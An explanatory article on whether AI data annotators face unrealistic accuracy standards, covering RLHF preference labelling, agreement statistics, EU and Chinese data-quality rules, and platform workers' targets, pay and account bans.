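# Are the people who train and label AI systems held to an unrealistic standard, and what does that do to the data?

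## What do the people who train AI do, and what counts as a mistake?

Data annotation means adding labels, answers or judgements to raw material such as text, images and video, so that developers can use it to train or test AI systems. An annotator may draw a box around every person in a photograph, write the reply a chatbot should have given, or pick the better of two replies. Developers and their contractors then check the work, usually by comparing it with someone else's. Whether these checks hold annotators to an unrealistic standard depends on what the tasks involve and what the checkers count as a mistake.

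### The tasks and who does them

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) sorts annotators' work into labelling, evaluation and production. Labelling means identifying and categorising things, such as naming the species of a plant in a picture. Evaluation means judging something that already exists, either against a rubric (a written list of grading criteria) or by the annotator's own preference. Production means making new data, such as a video caption or an example answer.

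Rubric writing fits none of these neatly, because the annotator writes the standard that others will apply. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on such a project. Nobody told her whose model she was training. The workers invented questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. One task took hours, and other workers later reviewed the result.

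AI companies need rubrics because computers can't automatically check some kinds of work. A computer can test whether code runs, so a model can improve at programming by trial and error, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like.

Harvey and colleagues note that developers often outsource annotation to low-wage workers in lower-income countries. At the other end of the market, platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit people with credentials. In October 2026, the Turkish news site bianet said these included coders, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, add medical doctors and PhD holders who grade model answers.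 *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on specialists' pay, reports that some write problems hard enough to make a model fail and then correct its reply. Others do simpler work, such as a trained video editor in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, who writes captions for everything that happens in a clip and rates the quality of AI-generated videos.

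The published head counts come from the companies and measure different things. Mercor has said that about 30,000 professionals work for it in a given week and that its network has more than 100,000, while Surge says it has hundreds of thousands of gig workers.

### From one comparison to a trained model

A large language model is first trained to predict the next words in a text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that a model left at this stage tends to reproduce whatever its training text contained, including harmful passages. The dominant remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in three stages. Developers first train the model further on example answers. People then compare several of the model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which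 answer people would prefer. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version.

AI training uses comparisons because they are easier for people to make. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that choosing the better of two answers takes much less effort than writing an ideal one.

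*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the full process the chipmaker NVIDIA used to build a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Each annotator saw a conversation and two replies from different models. They rated one reply slightly better, better or much better than the other, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, or marked neither as valid. They also explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but could not use a language model. Three to five people judged each pair independently, drawn from a pool of more than 6,400 in 77 countries and regions.

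The next step was adjudication, in which a reviewer or a rule settles the final label. The team threw out any pair that even one person had marked as having no valid reply. For each remaining pair, it kept the three verdicts closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise took their rounded average. Suppose five people answered −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The rule keeps −2, −2 and −1, the average rounds to −2, and the final label marks the first reply as better. The verdicts of the two people who preferred the second reply are not used in training.

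The reward model is a language model with an added layer that puts out a single number, r, for each reply. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Training then shifts the scores so that the replies people chose become more probable. The penalty for each label is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the reply the annotator chose. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. A surprising label therefore moves the scores further than an expected one, whether the annotator spotted something subtle or clicked the wrong button.

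Wang and colleagues used a scaled version of this procedure and left ties out. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the reward model built from the general, science and coding judgements, but only to 69.8 with the one built from the multilingual judgements. The choice of judgements therefore matters a good deal, although the two sets differ in their prompts and vendors as well as their annotators.

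Commercial developers usually repeat this process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that they keep updating the comparisons and the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes vendors who deliver data in weekly batches, and developers who expect to discard more of the early ones. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but they depend just as much on the annotator's choice.

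Preferring an incorrect answer is not necessarily a mistake in such a task. As the textbook points out, the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and a model can learn from a well-judged choice between two wrong answers. What counts as a mistake also depends on the instructions. Wang and colleagues told their coding annotators to weigh comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained on those judgements alone picked the better answer in only 54.8% of coding cases on JudgeBench, a benchmark that judges code only on correctness. They suspect that the instructions explain the poor result. If so, annotators who did exactly what they were told produced labels that look bad by a different standard.

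### Gold labels, agreement and kappa

Checkers can measure an annotator's accuracy by comparing her answers with gold labels, which are answers that somebody, usually an expert, has decided in advance are correct. An annotator who matches 47 of 50 gold labels has an accuracy of 94%, and an accuracy target is the share she has to match. Gold labels cover only a sample of the work because, as Harvey and colleagues explain, a team that already knew the true answer to every item would not need annotators. Interviewees in their study also warned that checks based on an unrepresentative sample will keep missing the same problems.

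Alternatively, a team can measure agreement by giving the same item to several people and counting how often their answers match. Many teams go further and treat the majority answer, called a "silver label", as if it were the truth.

Raw agreement misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Take two people who screen comments without reading them, each answering "yes" at random 90% of the time. Both say yes on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say no on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, corrects for this:

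κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the two people who didn't read the comments, both are 0.82, so kappa is 0. If they had read the comments, given the same share of yes answers and agreed on 91%, kappa would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. When yes and no are equally common, chance agreement is only 50%, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0.64.

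For graded answers, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a four-step disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-step disagreement. Reported values for preference datasets vary widely. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268 for the MultiPref dataset and 0.389 for preferences derived from the ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the paper that introduced the latter, reports agreement on helpfulness of 0.465 before quality checks and 0.706 after them. Wang and colleagues report 0.890.

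These figures are not directly comparable, since some concern ratings and others preferences, but a large part of the spread must come from cleaning. The 0.890 describes a dataset from which Wang and colleagues had already removed the outlying verdicts and the pairs on which people strongly disagreed. They credit the figure to this filtering, as well as to strict recruitment and quality control. It fairly describes the labels they released, but it is a poor guide to how often two careful people working separately will agree.

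Agreement between annotators also doesn't show that their labels are correct. Two annotators who mark every review containing the word "great" as positive will agree perfectly and misread the same sarcastic ones. Most of the annotation managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed pursued high agreement, partly because outsiders expect to see it, while admitting that it did not prove their labels right. There is no accepted threshold for "good" agreement.

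### Five sources of a "wrong" label

When an annotator's answer differs from the gold label or from other annotators' answers, the difference alone doesn't show why. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes, and each calls for a different fix.

They count a label as an error when the annotator did not follow the instructions. Their interviewees mostly described good-faith mistakes, such as getting tired or judging a text's sentiment by its keywords without reading it closely. The remedies are retraining, feedback and, eventually, removing annotators who do not improve. Tiredness can produce random errors, which do not depend on what an item contains. A keyword shortcut produces systematic errors, which recur on items of a certain kind, so a model can learn them as a rule.

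Ambiguity is a gap in the instructions that leaves more than one label defensible. One project from the interviews is an example, although the study discusses it in another connection. Researchers were marking trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and witnesses and lawyers kept interrupting one another. Without a rule in the guidelines, an exchange with three references to a woman's wanting sex could reasonably count once or three times. The team settled on larger units of text, which raised agreement but lost the repetition that linguists consider important to a listener. Better instructions or categories can fix this kind of problem, but retraining the annotators would not help. Rubrics that keep changing mid-project, a complaint of platform workers in bianet's report, create new ambiguity each time.

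An item is impossible to label, rather than ambiguous, when the item itself lacks the information the annotator needs. Another interviewee had crowdworkers judge the clarity of websites' terms of service. Stripping the web formatting made the text easier to handle but risked removing the bold type and font sizes that readers rely on. An annotator who sees only the stripped text may be unable to tell how clear the original page was, however good her instructions are. The team has to prepare the data differently or drop the item.

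Subjectivity arises when the label depends on the annotator's values, beliefs or assumptions. This happens even in tasks that sound factual, such as naming the skin tone of a person in a photograph. Harvey and colleagues recommend clearer instructions and categories here too, which works if the client wants everyone to apply one policy, but less well if the client wants to know what people think. In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) argue that whether annotators should draw on their own experience depends on the dataset's purpose: a developer who wants labels that follow a platform's rules on offensive speech may ask annotators to set that experience aside, while for another dataset it is the expertise the developer needs. Whether this kind of disagreement is a defect at all is a separate dispute.

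The last source is the annotator's identity. A label with unobjectionable content can still be wrong because the wrong sort of annotator supplied it. For example, if a project is meant to collect human preferences and a language model fills in the form, the data don't serve their purpose, even where a person would have given the same answer. The team has to screen out such annotators.

Of the sources of disagreement, only error is by definition a failure to follow the instructions. Yet managers often treat all low-agreement labels as errors and reject the work, according to research that Harvey and colleagues cite. They propose some inexpensive ways to tell the sources apart. Letting people mark an item as impossible to label separates faulty data from faulty instructions. Giving the same person the same item again later measures self-consistency, which helps separate ambiguity from subjectivity.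 Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, only 56 report measuring self-consistency.

The classification is based on a review of 132 publications from 1972 to 2026 and ten hour-long interviews in late 2025. All ten interviewees held research roles in North America and had annotated data, and nine had also managed annotation. The study did not sample the full-time annotators of outsourcing centres, and none of its three authors has worked as one. Harvey and colleagues call the sample small and unrepresentative and their analysis US-centric. The study is good evidence that the five sources exist and need separate treatment, but it cannot show how common each one is. A manager would need to know that before blaming the workforce or the guidelines.

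### When a standard is unrealistic

A standard is unrealistic if competent, careful people cannot meet it with the instructions, information and time they are given. A high target can therefore be realistic under the right conditions. Near-perfect accuracy may be a fair target for judging whether a clear photograph contains a face, while a much lower target may be out of reach if the task is vague, or if it is clear but people get only half the time they need.

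The complaint that annotators have to be flawless can refer to different demands, one of which is a numerical accuracy target. Suppose that a tenth of the items in a test are ambiguous, each with two equally defensible labels, and that the gold label records one of the two. A careful annotator will get the clear items right and match about half of the others, for an expected accuracy of 95%. She can't expect to reach a target of 98% through care alone, but she could reach it by learning the habits of whoever set the gold labels. That would raise her score without improving her understanding of the items. Denton and colleagues cite research in which workers did something similar, judging doubtful items from the client's standpoint instead of resolving the ambiguity.

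Even without setting a target, a project can separately require labelers to match a single right answer. This demand is built into the usual mathematics of RLHF, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes as assuming one stable preference behind all the labels and treating disagreement as noise. Some of the managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed their items were truly ambiguous but still needed one final label for each, because the next step in their project required it.

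A legal or public expectation of error-free data applies to the finished dataset. It does not translate directly into a standard for individuals, because a dataset can be more accurate than the people who labeled it. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The gain shrinks if they tend to make mistakes on the same items, and it disappears if all three give the same wrong answers because they misread the instructions in the same way.

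## Does anyone demand flawless training data?

The European Commission demanded error-free data in April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 10 of the proposal required the data behind certain AI systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Read literally, the rule would have put a developer in breach for one wrong label in a million. Academic critics questioned whether anyone could enforce it, and lawmakers had softened it by the time they adopted the Act in 2024. Chinese regulators softened a similar rule in 2023, within three months of proposing it.

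### How the European wording changed

The first wording would have been hard to enforce even with unlimited money. The labels that developers check against can also be wrong, and "free of errors" has no clear meaning where the instructions are ambiguous.

The law firm Baker Botts describes another proposed version, which would have required data sets, including their labels, to be "appropriately vetted for errors". Under that wording, a developer who checked carefully would have complied even if some errors remained.

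The adopted text keeps error-free data as the goal but no longer requires developers to reach it. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data sets must be complete and without errors only "to the best extent possible", given the system's intended purpose, and they need only be "sufficiently representative". *Recital 67*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shows that lawmakers meant the same qualified standard to cover data sets "including the labels".

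Other parts of Article 10 also allow for imperfect data. Developers must manage their data, including its annotation and labelling, in ways appropriate to the system's purpose. They must identify any gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. They can meet the quality criteria with a combination of data sets, so one set can make up for the weaknesses of another. The article sets no accuracy target for annotators and contains no percentages.

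"To the best extent possible" could still turn out to be a strict standard. Another round of review would improate almost any data set, so a regulator could argue that a developer who stopped early had not done everything possible. The developer could answer that the intended purpose sets the limit, and that more checking is pointless once the remaining errors are too few to affect how the system works. The text doesn't settle which reading is right, but the second fits better with the rest of the article, which asks only for "appropriate" data management.

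The unqualified demand still appears in a short summary that the Commission has put above the official text: data sets must be "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The Commission warns that its summaries are not legally binding, but anyone who reads only the summary will think the law contains a standard that lawmakers gave up.

Article 10 applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. If such a system does not involve training a model, the article covers only its test data. General-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act. Much of the work of comparing and writing chatbot answers therefore falls outside Article 10, unless a developer uses the data for a high-risk system.

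Developers of high-risk systems do not have to comply yet either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, postponed the high-risk duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. So if annotators face impossible targets today, Article 10 does not legally require their employers to set them.

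### China's draft and final rules

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), includes the Chinese original. The draft required companies to be able to "ensure" (保证, which means to guarantee) that their training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse. It also required model output to be "true and accurate".

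Webster and Toner's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of specialists' reactions, records the main objections. Helen Toner, then on the board of OpenAI, called the data rules demanding and vague. She argued that the supply of data already limited the best models, and that Chinese developers would probably struggle to assemble enough under such a rule. She also thought it might push them to build better filters. Another contributor, Kimball Chen, complained that the draft did not define truth, so nobody could tell whether an incomplete answer would count as false.

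Toner was writing about the enormous quantities of text that companies scrape from the web. Developers have far more control over labels they commission, so her objection is weaker for annotation, while Chen's applies to both scraped text and commissioned labels.

The Chinese central government's final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect that August. They require companies to take "effective measures" to increase the accuracy of their training data, and similar measures to improve what their models generate. They drop both of the draft's guarantees and its fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, although other laws still provide for penalties. The rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China.

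Article 8 of the final rules requires a company that uses human labelling to write "clear, specific, and feasible" labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels, check samples for accuracy and give annotators the necessary training. Inspectors can ask the company to explain its labelling rules. These duties fall on the company, so if its instructions are too vague for a careful person to follow, it has broken the rule even if it blames the annotators. Because the company has to check only samples, some wrong labels will get through.

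### A 5% limit on failed safety labels

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, later set more detailed requirements. It separates functional labels, used to train a model to carry out tasks, from safety labels, used to train it to respond safely. In one example of safety labelling, a user asks how to download pirated software. The annotator writes a reply that refuses, explains that piracy is illegal and suggests buying the software or using a free legal alternative.

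Each safety label needs approval from at least one reviewer. If more than 5% of the safety labels in a batch fail the safety check, the organisation running the project must discard the whole batch. A batch of 2,000 safety labels can therefore pass with up to 100 failures. The organisation must also correct the failures it finds in a batch that passes, so the 5% limit applies before correction and the finished data should have fewer failures.

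How strict the limit is depends partly on batch size. Suppose that annotators fail the check on 4% of items, that their failures are independent, and that checkers apply the 5% limit to each batch separately. A batch of 100 labels would then exceed the limit about 21% of the time, but a batch of 1,000 would exceed it only about 5% of the time. A discarded batch also contains mostly good labels, and the standard has no rule on paying annotators for them.

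Functional labels have no numerical pass rate. Somebody must check a sample from every batch by hand, and if the sample contains any illegal or "unhealthy" information, the whole batch is void. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), defines this mainly as 29 kinds of content, including incitement to subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. This rule is the closest either country's current rules come to demanding perfection, though it concerns forbidden content and not accuracy in general. Some of the categories, such as harming the national image, are matters of judgement, so an annotator could break the rule without realising it.

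The consequences of finding an ordinary mistake are less clear. The English translation of the companion standard requires a batch to go back for relabelling if the sample contains inaccurate content. The Chinese text of the annotation standard can be read as requiring new labels only for the inaccurate items. If 1% of the labels in a large batch are wrong and the checker samples 100 of them, there is a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake, so under the stricter reading, annotators who were 99% accurate would have to redo most of their batches. With a sample of 20, the chance falls to 18%. Neither standard sets a sample size for functional labels.

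The companion standard also contains two higher figures, which measure whether developers have filtered out forbidden content, not whether labels are accurate. When assessors check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, 96% must pass, and when they check at least a tenth of the data with software, 98% must pass. To assess annotation accuracy, assessors examine the labelling rules and the records of the work, including evidence that a person approved each safety label. A developer with thorough records could pass this part of the assessment even if its reviewers had approved many doubtful labels.

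Annotators must attend training and pass an exam on the law, the labelling rules, the software and how to recognise risky content. They must retake the exam periodically, and those who fail can lose their permission to work. The standards set no pass mark or individual accuracy target. If annotators disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision and can discard the item or send it back. The organisation must also log who made each faulty label, who corrected it and when. The rules clearly provide for mistakes, but managers could also use the log to count each person's errors.

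Annotators may face stricter targets than these. The State Administration for Market Regulation also requires the quality of safety labels to satisfy the client, who can ask for much more than 95%. However, the catalogue entry *GB/T 45674-2025 English PDF* lists the annotation standard as recommended, so it is not binding on its own. The companion standard, also recommended, is meant to support the official registration of AI services, which gives developers a practical reason to follow both. In a note to its translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

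The draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), already included the 5% limit. It also recommended that safety labels make up at least 30% of the labels for fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's answers. The final version recommends only 3% of all labels. Developers including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to write it, and would have had good reason to object to a limit they expected to break. The 5% limit stayed in the final version, which suggests they thought it was achievable but doesn't show how often annotators meet it.

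### What the public expects

Both the European and the Chinese rules make companies responsible for the data. The public could still expect more of annotators than the law requires, but this is hard to infer from how people react to a machine's mistakes.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to stake money on forecasts by either an algorithm or a human. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. This double standard favours people. If it extended to AI training at all, the public might forgive an annotator for a mistake that it would not forgive in the finished system.

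People don't always judge machines more harshly, either. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants about fatal crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one of them had made an error, participants put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less. The experiment concerned whoever was controlling the car, so it doesn't show how people would judge someone who had mislabeled a pedestrian in the training data years earlier.

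Without a direct test, the claim that the public expects annotators to be flawless is only a guess. Researchers could describe a harmful mistake by a model and vary whether it came from an annotator clicking the wrong button, the developer writing a confusing instruction, or the user ignoring a warning. Participants would divide the blame and say how many mistakes they would accept from a careful annotator. The researchers would first have to explain what annotators do, which could influence the answers.

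### Perfection, best effort or process

The official texts are easier to classify, although several of them mix different kinds of demand.

| Text | What it requires | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU proposal, 2021 | Data "free of errors and complete" | Perfection, later dropped |
| EU Article 10, current text | The same "to the best extent possible", with appropriate data management | Best effort and process |
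| Chinese draft rules, 2023 | A guarantee of accurate data | Perfection, later dropped |
| Chinese final rules, 2023 | Effective measures to increase accuracy; labelling rules, training and sample checks | Best effort and process |
| Chinese annotation standard, 2025 | Review and records; no more than 5% failed safety labels in a batch; no forbidden content in samples of functional labels | Documented process with numerical limits |

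None of the current texts requires an individual annotator to be flawless, but they may indirectly encourage strict targets. A company that has to show it did its best needs something to record, and a high accuracy target for its contractors is easy to set and document. Clearer instructions would often improve the data more, but they take longer to write, and it is harder to prove that they are good enough.

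## How accurate must workers be, and what happens if they fall short?

Accuracy figures from annotation projects of the past decade range from about 95% to 98%, and a few annotators report that they are allowed no errors at all. Some of these figures are what each annotator has to achieve, while others are what a team delivers after reviewers have corrected its work. The difference matters because a dataset that falls short usually goes back for more corrections, whereas an annotator who falls short can lose pay or access to the work.

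### Targets from 2017 to 2026

The Chinese search company Baidu wanted workers to be more than 95% accurate when writing answers for DuReader, a dataset of 200,000 questions from Baidu users. *DuReader* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 800 workers wrote the answers and 52 experts judged them. On the first pass, the workers were around 90% accurate. The experts corrected the answers they considered wrong, and then other experts checked a 5% sample from each of 20 groups of data. If a group scored below 95%, the people responsible for it, including the experts, had to revise it. This continued until the whole dataset reached 95%.

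The difficulty of the task probably explains the shortfall. Workers had to read up to five full documents and answer in their own words, and about 40% of the questions asked for opinions, such as whether wisdom teeth have to come out. An easier job in the same project was to decide whether a search query was a question, and workers did this with over 98% accuracy, even with only one person labelling each query. A 95% target would have been lenient for that job, but the team reached it for the written answers only with the help of reviewers.

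Indian annotation firms a few years later usually achieved about 98% accuracy. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars, as well as managers and clients in several countries. A quality analyst checked every label, a senior analyst rechecked a random sample, and a project manager made a final check before delivery. The 98% figure is the accuracy after all three checks, so it doesn't show how accurate the annotators' original labels were.

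Three of the annotators said their firms pushed for zero errors. Another gave a safety reason for aiming that high, saying that wrong data could lead to a defective car. How hard a standard is to meet depends on whether accuracy is measured per object or per image. If an annotator labels 99% of objects correctly, and her errors are independent, she will get every object right in only about 60% of the images that contain 50 objects.

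The Indian firms also set daily quotas. Managers often based these on the average speed of a test group, so slower annotators were bound to struggle. Once most annotators could meet a quota, firms commonly raised it. One annotator's quota went from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Work that a checker sent back did not count towards the quota, and firms did not pay for extra hours. A firm with these rules can tighten its accuracy standard without paying for the additional time the work takes.

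Current targets are harder to find, perhaps because many annotators have signed non-disclosure agreements. One 2025 figure comes from a Texas worker at GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies annotators to Google. The worker said the company expected 97% accuracy but provided almost no training, and that its written guidance did not cover the range of AI answers people had to rate. The account appears in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them.

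That survey calls for some caution because its organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with grievances. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which helped to produce it, also campaigns for better conditions in the industry. The 97% figure comes from one worker and may not apply to other projects. However, it is close to the older figures, and here the requirement applies to the annotators themselves.

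On the platforms that recruit credentialed specialists, the 2026 complaints are about ratings rather than accuracy percentages. Annotators told bianet that colleagues openly worried that a single poorly rated task would get them removed. They described a fear rather than a written rule, but workers who share it have to work as if the target were 100%.

### Accuracy as the client defines it

A 97% target also doesn't specify who decides which answers are right. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews between 2019 and 2021, mainly with annotators on three platforms in Venezuela and at an outsourcing firm in Argentina. In the instructions they read, an answer was accurate if it matched what the client believed to be true. An engineer who commissions such work defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines."

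It is often reasonable to judge annotators by the client's definitions. If a client asks for police cars to be labelled separately from other cars, an annotator who ignores the instruction has made a mistake. It is less reasonable when the client has not explained the category, or when the annotator knows more about the subject. A Venezuelan annotator named Yolima lost accuracy on pictures of bathrooms because the American labels for showers and taps did not match what she would have called them. Another, Gonzalo, had to mark hateful posts and said that the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful. He could follow the client's rule once he knew it, but the examples in the instructions were too basic for him to work out which posts the client would count as hateful.

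Sometimes clients add a rule after the work is finished. Wang and colleagues describe a client who rejected a set of road images because the annotators had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guidelines did not include. One annotator objected that the distinction made no difference in some of the images because a fence would keep the car off the verge. The firm dismissed the objection as laziness and recorded the result as the annotators' error, although the instructions had been ambiguous.

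On the platforms Miceli and Posada studied, software checks workers' answers. It compares them with gold labels, treats the majority answer as correct, and treats an answer as spam if the worker answered the same item differently before.

These checks can penalise careful workers, who may change their minds about an ambiguous item for a good reason or notice a detail that most people missed. Software faults can also penalise them, and Yolima said that annotators warned one another about tasks with a bug that marked correct work as wrong.

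### What a 20-question test can tell

Even a well-designed test will fail some good annotators by chance. Suppose a platform asks 20 gold questions with yes-or-no answers and admits anyone who makes at most one error, and an annotator is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The probability that she makes no errors is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The probability that she makes exactly one is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19, or about 0.38. She therefore passes about 74% of the time and fails about 26%, even though her accuracy equals the pass mark of 19 out of 20.

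If 5% of the gold labels in the platform's question pool are wrong, a flawless annotator matches each gold label with a probability of 0.95, so she too passes only about 74% of the time. The annotator who is right 95% of the time matches a gold label when both are right or both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Her probability of a match is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, which lowers her chance of passing to about 42%.

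| Annotator's true accuracy | Chance of passing, all gold labels right | Chance of passing, 5% of gold labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 74% |
| 95% | 74% | 42% |
| 90% | 39% | 21% |
| 80% | 7% | 4% |

The test is good at screening out careless people, since someone who answers at random has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of passing. It is much worse at separating good annotators from mediocre ones. Even when every gold label is correct, 39% of annotators who get one item in ten wrong still pass.

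A longer test better separates annotators who are right 90% of the time from those who are right 97% of the time. If the platform asks 200 questions and allows 10 mismatches, fewer than 1% of the first group pass, while the pass rate for the second rises from 88% to 96%. But this works only if the gold labels are correct. If 5% of them are wrong, a flawless annotator's chance of passing the longer test drops to 58%, because she can expect about 10 mismatches, the most the test allows. A platform that doubts its gold labels would do better to correct them or lower the pass mark than to add questions.

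Repeating the test also makes a failure more likely. Some employers test continually. A worker for Telus, another contractor that supplies annotators, said the company rated people weekly using quality control tasks. If a platform gave the 20-question test every week and removed people the first time they failed, an annotator who was right 95% of the time would have a 29% chance of still being on the platform after four weeks, even with perfect gold labels. Over a year, the rule would remove nearly everyone with that level of accuracy.

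These figures depend on the assumptions. If the platform used one fixed set of 20 questions with exactly one wrong gold label, a flawless annotator would always pass. Real errors also tend to cluster on hard questions, so results would vary with the questions drawn.

### Rejected work and closed accounts

In the Indian firms, people who made mistakes mostly had to redo the work. Managers also tested annotators periodically to find those who might need more training. The platforms in Venezuela were harsher. One instruction document warned that people who gave low-quality responses "will be banned and not paid". Another told annotators to check each scene for sensor faults before starting, because they would not be paid for labelling a faulty one, even though the client had supplied it.

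Banned annotators could also lose money they had already earned. The platforms paid out only after a balance reached a minimum of between $5 and $12, and anyone banned before then lost the balance. Typical earnings were about $20 a week. An annotator named Juan told Miceli and Posada that his platform closed his account even though his accuracy score was high. He never learned why, and he believed that asking in the platform's official chat could get him banned. He opened a second account with the same email address, worked for a week, and lost that account and its earnings too.

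US annotators describe similar problems, though not on the same scale. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of respondents had been suspended (the report inconsistently calls this "nearly a quarter"), and 88% of those went without pay during the suspension. Only 14% said their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. When the standards are unclear, a suspended annotator may not know whether the cause was her accuracy, her speed or an automatic flag.

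One former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, received a notice of a community guidelines violation. Support replied with what looked like a template. Three months later, a manager who knew the worker's record got the account restored, which suggests that the platform never had a strong case. Another former Outlier worker, a business specialist, appealed after a non-specialist marked an answer down. The worker said managers often discouraged such appeals and told people to raise their average by completing more tasks. That may repair a worker's average, but it leaves any wrong verdict in the data.

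Time limits make accuracy targets harder to meet. Among the survey's respondents, 69% had to keep to average estimated times for tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. A Telus worker described being paid for five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even though the video might last three hours. The worker would have to watch most of it unpaid or sample it and risk missing a violation.

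On some Outlier projects, the task expired when time ran out and the annotator was paid nothing. On one project, annotators had two hours to provoke an AI system into misbehaving, and those who failed went unpaid. This is an odd way to test a model, since the developer also learns something useful when a system resists two hours of skilled attack.

Annotators can protect themselves by skipping tasks they can't do properly. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them to someone else at least occasionally because of the time limits. Some workers who rate answers from Google's Gemini now have less freedom to do this. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage them to pass on specialised material if they lacked the expertise, but in late 2024 it began asking them to rate the parts they understood.

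Higher pay does not remove the pressure. A communications specialist, whom bianet calls Victoria, worked through a talent broker for a leading AI laboratory. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and the project withheld pay for work that ran over. The workforce tripled, and her hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. The lack of available tasks cost her more than any rejection. In April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims by its contractors, including complaints about unpaid time in queues. These cases do not show how many specialists lose work over their accuracy.

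### Approval rates and the work needed to earn them

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a rejection can limit which jobs an annotator can get later. Clients can approve or reject each completed task, and can restrict new tasks to people with a minimum number of approvals or approval rate. Better-paid tasks often have these restrictions. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) cites a median wage of $4.14 an hour for tasks that required a minimum number of approvals, compared with $2.54 across the platform.

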